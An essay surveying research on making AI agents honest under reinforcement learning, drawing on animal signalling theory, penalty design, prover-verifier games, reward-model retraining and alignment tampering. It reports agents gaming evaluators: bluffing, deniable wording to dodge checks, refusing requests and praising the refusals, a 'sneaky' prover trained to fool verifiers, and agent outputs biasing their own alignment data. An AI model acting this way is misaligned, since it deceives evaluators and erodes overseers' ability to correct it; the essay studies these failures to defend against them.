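The experiments on committing first and on debate training used tasks with a correct answer, which essays, personal advice and research plans lack. Yang and colleagues point out that these open-ended tasks can have several good outcomes, and that the quality of an outcome may depend on context or on consequences that appear much later. Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies works on such tasks.

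A judge can't check an essay by comparing it with one it wrote itself, but Zhou suggests that it could commit to a list of requirements before reading the essay. In the closest test so far, Liu and colleagues gave non-reasoning judges criteria written by their trusted judge, but the agents trained against them still did poorly by the trusted judge's standards. Liu and colleagues also included a rule against manipulative outputs in the judges' prompts before training, because early experiments had produced them, but one agent still learned to refuse requests and praise its refusals.

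A list that required an essay to name and explain several habits should have caught that refusal. But an agent trained against the list might name several habits and explain them badly.

Debate may also be harder to judge on these tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a task has no objective answer, a judge may struggle to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. Their critic raised trivial objections to wording even in maths problems, and essays leave far more room for such objections.

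Even checking whether debate had worked would be difficult. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. But Liu and colleagues' agent fooled a similar judge with its refusals.

An evaluator can still check parts of an open-ended answer by looking up quotations, recalculating figures and running any code. But if the reward covers only those parts, an agent that loses marks for false quotations may stop quoting anything.

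## Making false claims cost more than true ones

An evaluator can rarely check everything an agent claims. If a caught false claim and an admission of failure both earn nothing, the agent loses nothing by bluffing. Penalizing caught false claims makes every bluff risky without any extra checking. Biologists have debated for fifty years how disadvantages to the signaler keep animal signals honest, and their best-known answer wrongly placed those disadvantages on honest animals rather than dishonest ones.

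### Who has to pay

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. According to his "handicap principle", a peacock's train convinces peahens because only a male in excellent condition could survive with it. Critics objected that natural selection should remove waste, but most biologists accepted the idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990.

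In Grafen's model, a male's fitness is

r^0.3 × g^s,

where r is how favourably females respond to him, g is his quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the size of his signal. The second factor is his chance of survival. Each extra unit of signal multiplies that chance by g, so a male of quality 0.8 loses a fifth of it and a male of quality 0.4 loses three fifths. A large signal therefore pays only for a good male.

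*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that an honest signal of quality need not be a handicap, contrary to what Grafen had concluded. It describes a hypothetical signal that does senders no harm unless they exaggerate their quality, in which case it kills them. Every sender would signal honestly and so suffer no harm. Milder penalties have nearly the same effect if they rise steeply enough just above the sender's true quality.

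The penalty that matters is therefore the one a liar would face. Biologists can't measure it by observing honest animals, and a developer can't judge it by how often the agent is penalized. If the agent is almost never penalized, the penalty may be deterring false claims, or the checks may be missing them. The developer could find out which by planting known false claims among the outputs and counting how many the checks catch.

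Easily produced signals of this kind seem to exist. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A larger bib is easy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their fighting ability. Lachmann and colleagues, who note that the example is somewhat contentious, attribute the difference from peacocks to what the receiver can verify. A sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, but a peahen can't inspect a male's genes before she mates, so any deterrent to exaggeration has to come from the difficulty of growing the train.

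Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved in general that the cost of signalling to honest senders doesn't determine whether honesty is stable. Honest signals can cost their senders nothing or even benefit them. Grafen's signals were costly because he assumed that larger signals always cost more and that the worst males don't signal at all. Peacocks don't fit the handicap principle well, since males with longer trains can take off faster than those with shorter ones.

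Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want biologists to stop speaking of costs altogether and speak instead of trade-offs, which include what the sender gains. The dispute is partly about words, since Biernaskie and colleagues, who defend costly signalling theory, also regard the potential cost of faking as its central idea. But the newer account adds a useful prediction that deception appears when good and bad senders face the same trade-off, or when the trade-off disappears. For instance, some animals exaggerate their sexual displays when they are close to death and have little future to lose.

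### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game to study honest begging. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version with a parent and a chick. The chick knows whether it is needy or healthy and can beg, at a cost c, or stay silent. The parent sees only whether the chick begs, and decides whether to feed it.

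With food, the chick has a fitness of 1. Without food, a needy chick loses a and a healthy one loses b. Feeding costs the parent d. Because the two are related, each counts the other's fitness as a fraction k of its own. Here is an example with a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5, before any cost of begging:

| | Parent feeds the chick | Parent keeps the food |
|---|---|---|
| Needy chick's fitness | 1 | 0.2 |
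| Healthy chick's fitness | 1 | 0.7 |
| Parent's fitness | 0.8 | 1 |

The parent should feed a needy chick, since half of 0.8 is more than the 0.2 it gives up, but not a healthy one, since half of 0.3 is less. The healthy chick would still like the food. It gains 0.3 and counts half of its parent's loss, for a net gain of 0.2, while a needy chick's net gain is 0.7. If begging costs between 0.2 and 0.7, only needy chicks beg. In general, honesty requires

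a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

This looks like support for the handicap principle, but the honest chicks pay heavily. If half of all chicks are needy, these are the average results, with each animal counting half of the other's fitness:

| Arrangement | Parent | Chick |
|---|---|---|
| Honest begging, free for needy chicks | 1.325 | 1.3 |
| No begging, parent always feeds | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Honest begging that costs any chick 0.2 | 1.275 | 1.2 |
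| No begging, parent never feeds | 1.225 | 0.95 |

Honest begging that harms the chick leaves both parent and chick worse off than if the chick never signaled and the parent always fed it. Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues noticed this problem in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Hunger Game*. If only healthy chicks lost 0.2 by begging, needy ones could beg without a penalty and the parent would get its best result. That may not be possible in nature. If begging attracts predators, for example, the danger may be the same for every chick. An evaluator, however, can check claims first and penalize only the false ones.

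Learning programs don't necessarily discover honest signalling. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the game, and most settled on giving the resource without any signal. That works between relatives, but a trained agent loses nothing when it misleads its evaluator, which amounts to k = 0, and the agent would learn nothing from an evaluator that accepted everything. The penalty therefore has to provide all the deterrence against false claims that relatedness provides among the birds.

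### When the cost is too low

Begging may still carry some information when it costs too little to keep every chick honest. Suppose one chick in ten is needy and begging costs 0.1. If parents fed every beggar, every chick would beg, and parents would then do better to stop feeding. Parents and chicks can reach an equilibrium in which all the needy chicks beg, 44 percent of the healthy ones beg, and parents feed half of the beggars. One beggar in five is then needy, twice the share among all chicks.

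Kane and Zollman call this partly honest state a hybrid equilibrium. In their simulations of 1,000 random versions of the game, it evolved far more often than full honesty did in a matching set of games. It also prevailed when chicks could choose between two signals that reduced their fitness by different amounts. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* had also concluded that animals will almost never reach perfect honesty.

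Evidence from real birds is harder to get. Blue-footed boobies sometimes ignore a hard-begging chick for up to 20 minutes, which would fit the theory. But the biologist Hugh Drummond, quoted in Scientific American, suggests that the parents may be waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

The hybrid state depends on parents turning away half of the beggars. If a frozen judge instead accepts every convincing claim, an agent would keep gaining from more false claims, so a weak penalty would probably not hold its dishonesty at 44 percent.

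### How often to check

In the game, b was what a healthy chick lost by going without food. In training, let b be the reward for an accepted claim, q the probability that the evaluator catches a false one, and P the penalty when it does. A false claim earns, on average,

(1 − q)b − qP,

which is below zero when

q > b / (b + P).

With b = 1 and P = 9, lying fails to pay if the evaluator catches more than one false claim in ten. If the agent can also earn a smaller reward u by admitting that it doesn't know, the threshold falls to (b − u)/(b + P). These are the shares of false claims the evaluator has to catch when b = 1:

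| Penalty | Admission earns 0 | Admission earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% |

The first row shows the usual arrangement, in which an accepted answer earns 1 and everything else, including an admission, earns 0. An agent that can't solve a problem should then bluff unless the evaluator catches every false claim. Rewarding "I don't know" with 0.5, as Yue and Vance did, halves the checking needed to deter bluffing. It also gives the agent a reason to give up on any problem it expects to get right less than half the time.

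q depends on how many claims the evaluator checks and how good the checks are. If checking a false claim exposes it 80 percent of the time, the evaluator has to check 12.5 percent of claims to catch 10 percent of the false ones.

The formula also assumes that training follows the average reward, which isn't quite true of GRPO, the method Lyu and colleagues used. GRPO divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread. One large penalty increases the spread, which reduces the penalty's effect. In groups where nobody catches a lie, the spread is small, so training strongly reinforces the lies.

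If a group of eight answers contains four false claims and four admissions that earn no reward, and the penalty is 9, the evaluator has to catch about 28 percent of false claims before GRPO discourages them on average. The formula gives 10 percent. Raising the penalty to 99 only lowers the required catch rate to about 25 percent. Developers can make the formula hold again by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread.

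### False claims that escape the penalty

An agent's incentive to be honest depends on its chance of being caught, given everything it can observe as it writes. Suppose a developer checks 20 percent of tasks, but only textbook exercises, because those have known answers. These checks might catch nearly 20 percent of false claims overall, but the agent could learn to be honest on textbook exercises and bluff on everything else, where it has no chance of being caught. If the developer instead picks outputs to check at random, after the agent has written them, the agent can't predict which ones will be checked.

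Within a single answer, if the evaluator can check sums but not statements about why a company failed, an agent will tend to shift its false claims from the sums to the explanations. Agents can also avoid penalties by being vague. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes how people limit the risk of being penalised by keeping their meaning deniable, as when a driver hints at a bribe by wondering aloud to a police officer whether they could "take care of the ticket here". An agent might write that the tests "appear to pass", which a rater would read as success but a checker could not mark as false. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for the number of tests run and passed.

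A check that shares the evaluator's bias catches very few false answers. In one of Zhou's runs, the strictest judge accepted 57 percent of wrong answers, and adding two more judges lowered this by less than two percentage points. If a developer had rewarded an agent based on the strictest judge's verdicts and used the other two to check every accepted answer, the check would have caught fewer than 4 percent of the false ones. The penalty for a caught answer would then need to be more than 27 times the reward to cancel the expected gain from answering falsely. The penalty can be far smaller when the check uses independent evidence.

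A penalty also has to arrive in time for the training update that reinforces the claim. If an expert takes a week to find the error and the developer has already updated the agent with the original reward, the agent, like the dying animal, loses nothing by making the false claim.

### True claims that get penalised

Penalties also fall on honest mistakes. If an agent has a chance t of being right, answering earns on average

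b − (1 − t)q(b + P).

With b = 1, P = 9 and an evaluator that catches every error, the agent should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure. If the evaluator catches only half of the errors, the threshold drops to 80 percent. Thresholds this high may be right for medical advice, but a developer who wants first drafts or rough ideas would lose many useful answers.

People handle this partly by judging liars more harshly than those who make honest mistakes. Developers usually can't tell lies from mistakes in a model's output, but they can copy another human habit that Marsili describes. Confident statements persuade more than hedged ones and damage the speaker's reputation more when they turn out to be wrong. An agent could likewise receive a larger reward and risk a larger penalty for "certainly" than for "probably".

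Checks that wrongly penalise true claims do more damage. If a check penalises a share w of true claims and the penalty is 9, a true claim is worth 1 − 10w on average. At an error rate of 5 percent, a true claim loses half its value, and above 10 percent the agent does better by saying nothing. With a penalty of 99, that threshold falls to 1 percent. Combining a huge penalty with very rare checks saves money, but it works only if the checks almost never penalise a true claim.

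Lachmann and colleagues describe the same problem in sparrows. If birds often misread each other's bibs, even honest birds get into harmful fights. Yue and Vance's agent stopped naming former capitals after a judge only withheld its reward, so an added penalty would probably have made it stop sooner.

### Why length is a poor cost

Among people, length can be a useful cue to effort, because writing takes time, especially for someone who doesn't understand the subject. A language model produces a fluent false paragraph about as easily as a fluent true one, so senders of good and bad answers face the same trade-off. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* explains that nothing then stops both kinds of sender from using the same signal.

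Penalizing the agent for each word doesn't help, since the penalty is the same for true and false answers of the same length. It could even favour false answers, because the wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge became shorter during training, and an invented result takes fewer words than a real derivation.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* used an experiment with human players to compare signals that were simply costly with signals whose trade-offs depended on the sender's quality, and found that the second kind kept players honest. For an agent, passing tests it hasn't seen is a signal of the second kind, because this is easy only with a working program.

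The cost of producing a signal also tends to fall over time. Lachmann and colleagues point out that selection favours senders who produce the same signal at lower cost, whereas senders can't reduce a penalty that the receiver controls.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) gives a recent example from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for individual projects. Before language models, tailoring an application to a job took effort, and employers were willing to pay more for workers who did it. Once applicants could have a model do the tailoring, it took less effort and lost its value as a signal, so employers were no longer willing to pay more for it.

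Those employers at least changed their behaviour, but a reward model trained on their earlier choices would have kept scoring tailored applications higher, whether a person or an AI had written them.

### Training a verifier on deliberate falsehoods

Instead of raising the penalty, a developer can improve the checks by having a model produce convincing false claims for the checker to practise on. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They used a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier, and trained them in alternating rounds:

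1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using known answers and a mix of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover was told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did.

Training discouraged false claims in the helpful role by rewarding any correct solution more than any incorrect one, however convincing. This requires a known answer for every training problem.

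The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only a model had checked those solutions in training. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a model skilled at deceiving, and people who relied on their own judgement would be easier to fool than before.

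The helpful prover got about 60 percent of answers right, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. Accuracy was 57.0 percent for the solver, 56.9 percent for the translated solutions, and 22.3 percent for their version of the older method.

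The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee's version of the older method had to write its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may explain part of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

When the solver's answer is wrong, their reward also favours a defence that is slightly more convincing than average, although a developer would want one whose flaw is easy to see. Above the average, the translator loses more as its version becomes more convincing to the verifier, which should discourage it from defending errors well. But it loses most when its version is less convincing than average.

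### Can a very small cost be enough?

Economists have modelled penalties for lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the sender's penalty grows with the size of the lie, and if there is no penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) find that communication becomes perfect as the penalty shrinks towards zero, so a larger penalty doesn't always improve communication.

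In this model, the sender incurs two costs. The lying cost, with weight c, depends on how far the message is from what the sender should literally say. The deception cost, with weight e, depends on how far the receiver's resulting belief is from the sender's own. The two differ because language is imperfect. For example, grades may overstate or understate a worker's ability, so reporting them accurately can still mislead.

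When lying is expensive, the sender sticks to the literal message, including its flaws. When it is cheap, the sender corrects the flaws to avoid misleading the receiver, and also exaggerates by a fixed amount. The receiver expects the exaggeration and subtracts it. In this example, e = 1, the sender knows the truth exactly, and the truth and the flaws in language each have a variance of 1:

| Lying cost c | Receiver's remaining uncertainty | Average exaggeration | Sender's average loss |
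|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 99 | 49 |

At exactly zero the effect vanishes, and this kind of communication carries no information at all.

Tiny penalties may not be enough for AI agents. The result requires a positive deception cost, and without one, changing the lying cost affects only how much the sender exaggerates. It also requires messages with no upper limit, whereas a judge's scale might stop at 10. Most importantly, the receiver has to know how much exaggeration to expect and subtract it, which a frozen judge doesn't do. Bertomeu and Cheynel also caution against taking the limiting case literally, because the sender's losses grow without bound and a real sender would probably refuse to communicate.

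Their more practical proposal is to penalize misleading the receiver heavily but tolerate some literally false statements. Lachmann and colleagues explain why with the example of a buyer who learns that a car gets 20 miles per gallon. The buyer will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but not with one who said 10, although the two statements were equally false.

To apply this to an agent, a developer would have to measure readers' beliefs as well as the agent's statements. Raters could read an answer to a question with a known solution, then write down what they now believe and how sure they are. The agent's penalty would grow with the distance between that belief and the truth, so an answer containing only accurate sentences could still lose reward if it misled its readers.

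## Retraining the evaluator while the agent learns

An agent that trains against an evaluator for long enough may find a way around its thresholds and penalties, however well the developer sets them. The obvious response is to retrain the evaluator as the agent changes. Biologists have asked whether receivers of signals can keep up with senders in this way, and some have tested this with simulated animals.

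### Networks that evolved together

In *The evolution of exploitation and honesty in animal communication* (1995, summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), David Krakauer and Rufus Johnstone tried to reconcile the view that signalling is an arms race with the view that costs keep it honest. They simulated senders and receivers as neural networks and let both evolve.

*Neural network model*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, describes what seems to be the same experiment. Three-layer networks sent and received signals that had several dimensions. Senders varied in quality, and the receivers that found the best senders left the most offspring. The model ran with and without a cost of signalling.

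Costly signals ensured that receivers got some honest information, but they couldn't stop senders from making short-term gains by exploiting a bias. A bias didn't last long once senders began to exploit it, but selection and random drift kept producing new ones, so exploitation never ended for good.

This is probably because each time the network adjusts to the current signals, it gains new hidden preferences, which selection can't remove until a sender triggers them.

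When signals cost nothing, receivers quickly evolved to ignore them. Their hidden preferences then shrank, leaving senders less to exploit. A second slide, the University of Maryland's *Outcome*, reports that senders gained at the receivers' expense when signals had no cost. This may describe the period before receivers stopped responding.

A developer can't copy that last defence, because an evaluator that ignores the agent's outputs can't train the agent. The result with costly signals is somewhat encouraging, though, because each time exploitation returned, it ended because the receivers changed. If the evaluator is frozen, the first episode of exploitation can continue for the rest of training.

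Catteeuw and Manderick found in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* that learning can produce a similar mixture of honesty and dishonesty, even where honest signalling isn't evolutionarily stable. Honesty also sometimes failed to emerge where it was stable. So a developer who has shown that honesty is the agent's best policy under some set of penalties still has to check that training produces it.

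### Resistance and exaggeration

In 1998 Brett Holland and William Rice proposed chase-away selection, a model of what happens when exploitation harms the receiver. A male trait first attracts females through a bias they already have and leads them to mate too often or with the wrong males. Females that respond less strongly do better, so resistance spreads. The trait then attracts fewer females, and selection favours males with a larger version of it. Females evolve more resistance, and the cycle repeats.

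Retraining could set off the same cycle in a judge. Suppose an agent's answers have grown to 1,000 words and the new judge has learned to treat that length as normal. The agent now has to write more, perhaps 1,200 words, to earn a bonus for length. The cycle ends only if the judge learns to give no credit for extra length, rather than just raising the length it treats as normal.

Arak and Enquist (1995), in *Conflict, Receiver Bias and the Evolution of Signal Form*, modelled the receiver as a neural network with a "resistance" to signals. Conflict between sender and receiver and competition among senders both had an important influence on the cost and form of the signals that evolved. Training also involves both conflict and competition, the latter because methods such as GRPO compare each answer with others to the same question.

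### Traps that became reliable signals

Sometimes an evolutionary arms race ends with a signal that helps the receiver. Biologists call a signal a sensory trap if it imitates something that the receiver responds to for another reason. Males of some small freshwater fish in Mexico, called goodeids, have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, which females eat. Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez published evidence in 2005 that this trap had become an honest signal.

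*Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how males' yellow bands distracted females from real prey, so females evolved a higher threshold for responding to a quivering yellow shape. Males evolved a more conspicuous band, much as Holland and Rice's model predicts. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food but still found it attractive in a mate.

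Once females had separated the two responses, liking the band no longer made them miss meals. The band is also hard for males to produce, so females seem to benefit from using it to judge a male's quality. If every male could have grown a bright band equally easily, separating the responses would still have removed the harm, but the band would not have helped females judge males.

Female sea lampreys use a second cue to tell males from larvae. Lampreys migrating upstream to spawn follow the smell of larvae, which includes a compound called 3kPZS. Mature males attract females by releasing the same compound. A mature female has between a few days and a week to find a mate, and larvae live close to the nests, so following the wrong smell could keep her from mating. But larvae release more of another compound, PZS, than they do of 3kPZS, and males don't. Mature females stop being attracted to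 3kPZS when it comes with at least as much PZS.

Fissette and colleagues tested whether females make the same distinction earlier, during migration, when they should prefer larvae. They released tagged females in a Michigan river that splits around an island and pumped a different mixture of the two compounds into each channel, one in the ratio typical of larvae and the other in the ratio typical of males. The females showed no clear preference, and the researchers concluded that mating signals had become reliable without any change in the older response.

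The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Only 31 females chose a channel in this comparison, so it could easily have missed even a two-to-one preference. When the researchers used the natural odours of larvae and males instead, migrating females did prefer the larvae.

The lamprey's solution is still a useful model for retraining. Females kept a response that helps them find a good stream and added a second cue for when that response could mislead them. If an agent has learned to decorate weak answers with citations, a developer could keep the judge's preference for citations but have the judge check whether each cited page supports the claim. The comparison is limited because a male lamprey benefits when a female can tell him from a larva, whereas an agent gains nothing when a judge can tell its bad answers from good ones. The agent will probably learn to fake the second cue if it can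 do so easily.

### Fresh labels on the agent's current answers

A reward model first learns from the outputs of an agent that hasn't yet been trained on it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, explains that those outputs mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model becomes unreliable at the higher scores the agent later reaches. Some developers therefore train in rounds. In each round, people compare the current agent's outputs, the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, and the agent trains against the updated reward model.

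According to the review, the procedure is effective but expensive and slow. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much each round helps. The agent had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers and judged which new answers to 1,000 instructions were better.

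In the first round, the agent's true score became negative once its outputs reached a KL divergence of about 200 from the original ones. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at such distances if the agent had restarted from its original state in each round. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Part of that advantage presumably comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which had learned from the same number, so fresh data helps even when the amount stays the same. Using all the comparisons takes more compute in later rounds. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons in total instead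 of 4,000.

The agent's starting point in each round mattered even more. When Wolf and colleagues let the agent continue from its previous state, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had reduced the variety of its outputs, so it rarely produced better ones that the new reward model could reward. Starting each round partway between the old and new agents worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

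These results probably overstate how well human labels would work. Wolf and colleagues treated the large reward model's verdicts as the truth, so by definition no answer could fool their labeller. People can correct only the errors they notice, and Wen and colleagues' raters missed most of the trained agent's wrong answers to reading questions.

### Training on adversarial examples

Fresh labels reveal a weakness only after the agent has started to exploit it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for weaknesses beforehand by training a separate attacker. The attacker tries to write answers that the target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. Its reward is

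R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise.

Here R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1. The constant C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less reward than one above it. The attacker therefore has to get a score above the threshold from the target first, and then earns more reward by finding answers that the second model scores badly.

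The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an ordinary answer and label the ordinary one as better, without anyone having to read either. Then they add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Agents could then train for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models before reward hacking appeared.

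Large reward models were vulnerable too. The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against three leading models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

The method uses disagreement between reward models instead of human labels, but disagreement is a good substitute only when the answers are strange. In a simulated test, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and true quality for the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. The method would therefore tend to miss a fluent wrong answer that both reward models score highly, such as the neat but mistaken calculations that fooled all three of Zhou's judges. The attacker's eventual failure is also weak evidence of safety, because another attacker might search for different flaws.

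### A reward model that reads the agent's internal state

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model after every training step. They also give it the agent's hidden states, the numbers the agent computes internally as it processes an answer. Krebs and Dawkins described receivers of animal signals as mind-readers, and this reward model comes closer to mind-reading than any animal does because it has direct access to the agent's internal computation.

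The reward model reads the question and answer as usual and produces its own summary of them. An added component picks out relevant information from the agent's hidden states and produces a second summary. The score depends on

w × (first summary) + (1 − w) × (second summary),

where w starts at 1 and falls during training to a set minimum. The reward model thus relies more on the hidden states as it learns to interpret them. After each update to the agent, it scores the latest answers again and treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison. Only the added component and the final scoring layer learn from these comparisons, which keeps the cost low.

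On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares an agent's answers with a baseline's, an agent with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of 30.2 percent with a frozen reward model and 38.2 percent when the reward model's scoring layer was updated using the hidden states. Updating the layer without the hidden states gave 31.8 percent, and replacing them with random noise gave 26.4 percent. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons rose from 72.3 percent before the changes to 78.6 percent after training.

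The hidden states evidently contain something useful. But the method adds no outside labels, so if the reward model gives its highest score to a bad answer, the next update reinforces the mistake. The win rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from a model judge, and Liu and colleagues' agent fooled one on a similar benchmark. The accuracy gain is more convincing, although it was measured on ordinary answers rather than on an agent's attempts to exploit the reward model.

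### New exploits after a repair

Krakauer and Johnstone found that new biases keep appearing, and much the same happens in AI training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained agents for clinical counselling and creative writing. When the reward model stayed fixed, the reward kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

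The researchers first kept the reward model fixed and added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could propose a penalty for one habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge then checked every answer and subtracted 0.5 for each habit on the penalty list. A penalty stayed on the list until the agent stopped triggering it.

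In counselling, this process found 20 habits. Near the end of training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the benchmark, which might have favoured the method, but the gap was similar with a different grader, Kimi K3 (4.05 against 3.59).

Baldo and colleagues then used the list to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer had none of the habits and the rejected answer had at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original ones. When they trained an agent against the repaired model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, but most of the exploits were different.

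Retraining on fresh human labels might have worked better. The preferred answers in the new comparisons came from the top quarter of the original reward model's scores, so any bias missing from the list could remain in the data. Wolf and colleagues' reward models got new verdicts from a reliable source each time and became harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that an evaluator and an agent that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

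### When the better answers are also biased

Fresh labels can also give the evaluator a bias that the labellers don't have. A label records which answer is better but not why, and the agent being trained wrote both answers. If its better answers also tend to promote a brand, labellers will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to like the brand. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) is named after this process, in which an agent's own outputs skew the data used to align it. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know it is in training.

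In a demonstration, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best and worst as a comparison.

Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21 percent of the comparisons, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 percent. The figures for human labellers were similar, at 36.05 and 1.31 percent. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4 percent of the time when two answers were otherwise similar.

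A reward model whose only input was whether an answer mentioned AI would fit GPT-4.1's choices by giving the mention a bonus of ln(41.21/0.12), or about 5.8. The real reward model could also use the answer's quality, so its bonus for the mention was much smaller. With similar answers, it still scored the one that mentioned AI higher in 76.9 percent of cases, by an average of 0.61.

Training then amplified the bias. These are the shares of answers that mentioned AI:

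| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Picking the best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, with no trigger phrase needed | 45% | 97% |
| Best of 16, with biased answers only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on an ordinary Qwen agent, with the biased reward model | 10% | 21% |
| The same with an ordinary Llama agent | 11% | 15% |

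When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. The effect also appeared with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a tendency towards self-preservation. When only 5 percent of the comparisons had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, selecting the best of several answers amplified the bias about as much as it did with fully contaminated data.

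Hahm and colleagues tried replacing the reward model with four outside reward models that scored the answer without the word higher when the answers were otherwise similar. The bias still grew, because this agent's biased answers really were better. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a useless gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Even a perfect judge of quality would have favoured the biased answers, so the agent also needs good answers without the bias to learn from.

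Repeated retraining helped, but slowly. The bias still climbed rapidly in the first three rounds, then grew more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then the agents supplying the comparisons mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so both answers in a pair usually contained the word and the newer labels didn't favor it. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Two reward models designed to resist spurious features had a similar tradeoff. They kept the bias to 59 and 67 percent, but agents trained with them beat the original agent only 64 and 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for an agent whose bias reached 100 percent.

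Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and say it is unknown whether ordinary training produces such a link. A milder link seems plausible. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained on data about truthfulness picked up a political bias.

### When to retrain, on what, and what to hold back

Exploits spread at very different speeds, so a fixed retraining schedule is hard to justify. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick, another soon took over, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents trained for hundreds of steps before their scores jumped. A developer would do better to check the agent often and retrain the evaluator when its false-positive rate on questions with known answers starts to rise. If a trick appears in 0.1 percent of answers and doubles every 10 steps, it passes 10 percent after about 67 steps. Monthly human labels would come far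 too late, so the developer may need to apply penalties or pause training until they arrive.

Frequent checks also need to cover enough answers. The language model in Baldo and colleagues' method read two answers to each of 16 prompts and had to find a habit on at least two prompts. Even if it recognised every instance, each check would have only about a 4 percent chance of finding a habit that appears in 1 percent of answers. The chance rises to about 47 percent for a habit that appears in 5 percent of answers, and detection is nearly certain at 20 percent. Reading 300 answers would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a habit that appears in 1 percent of them.

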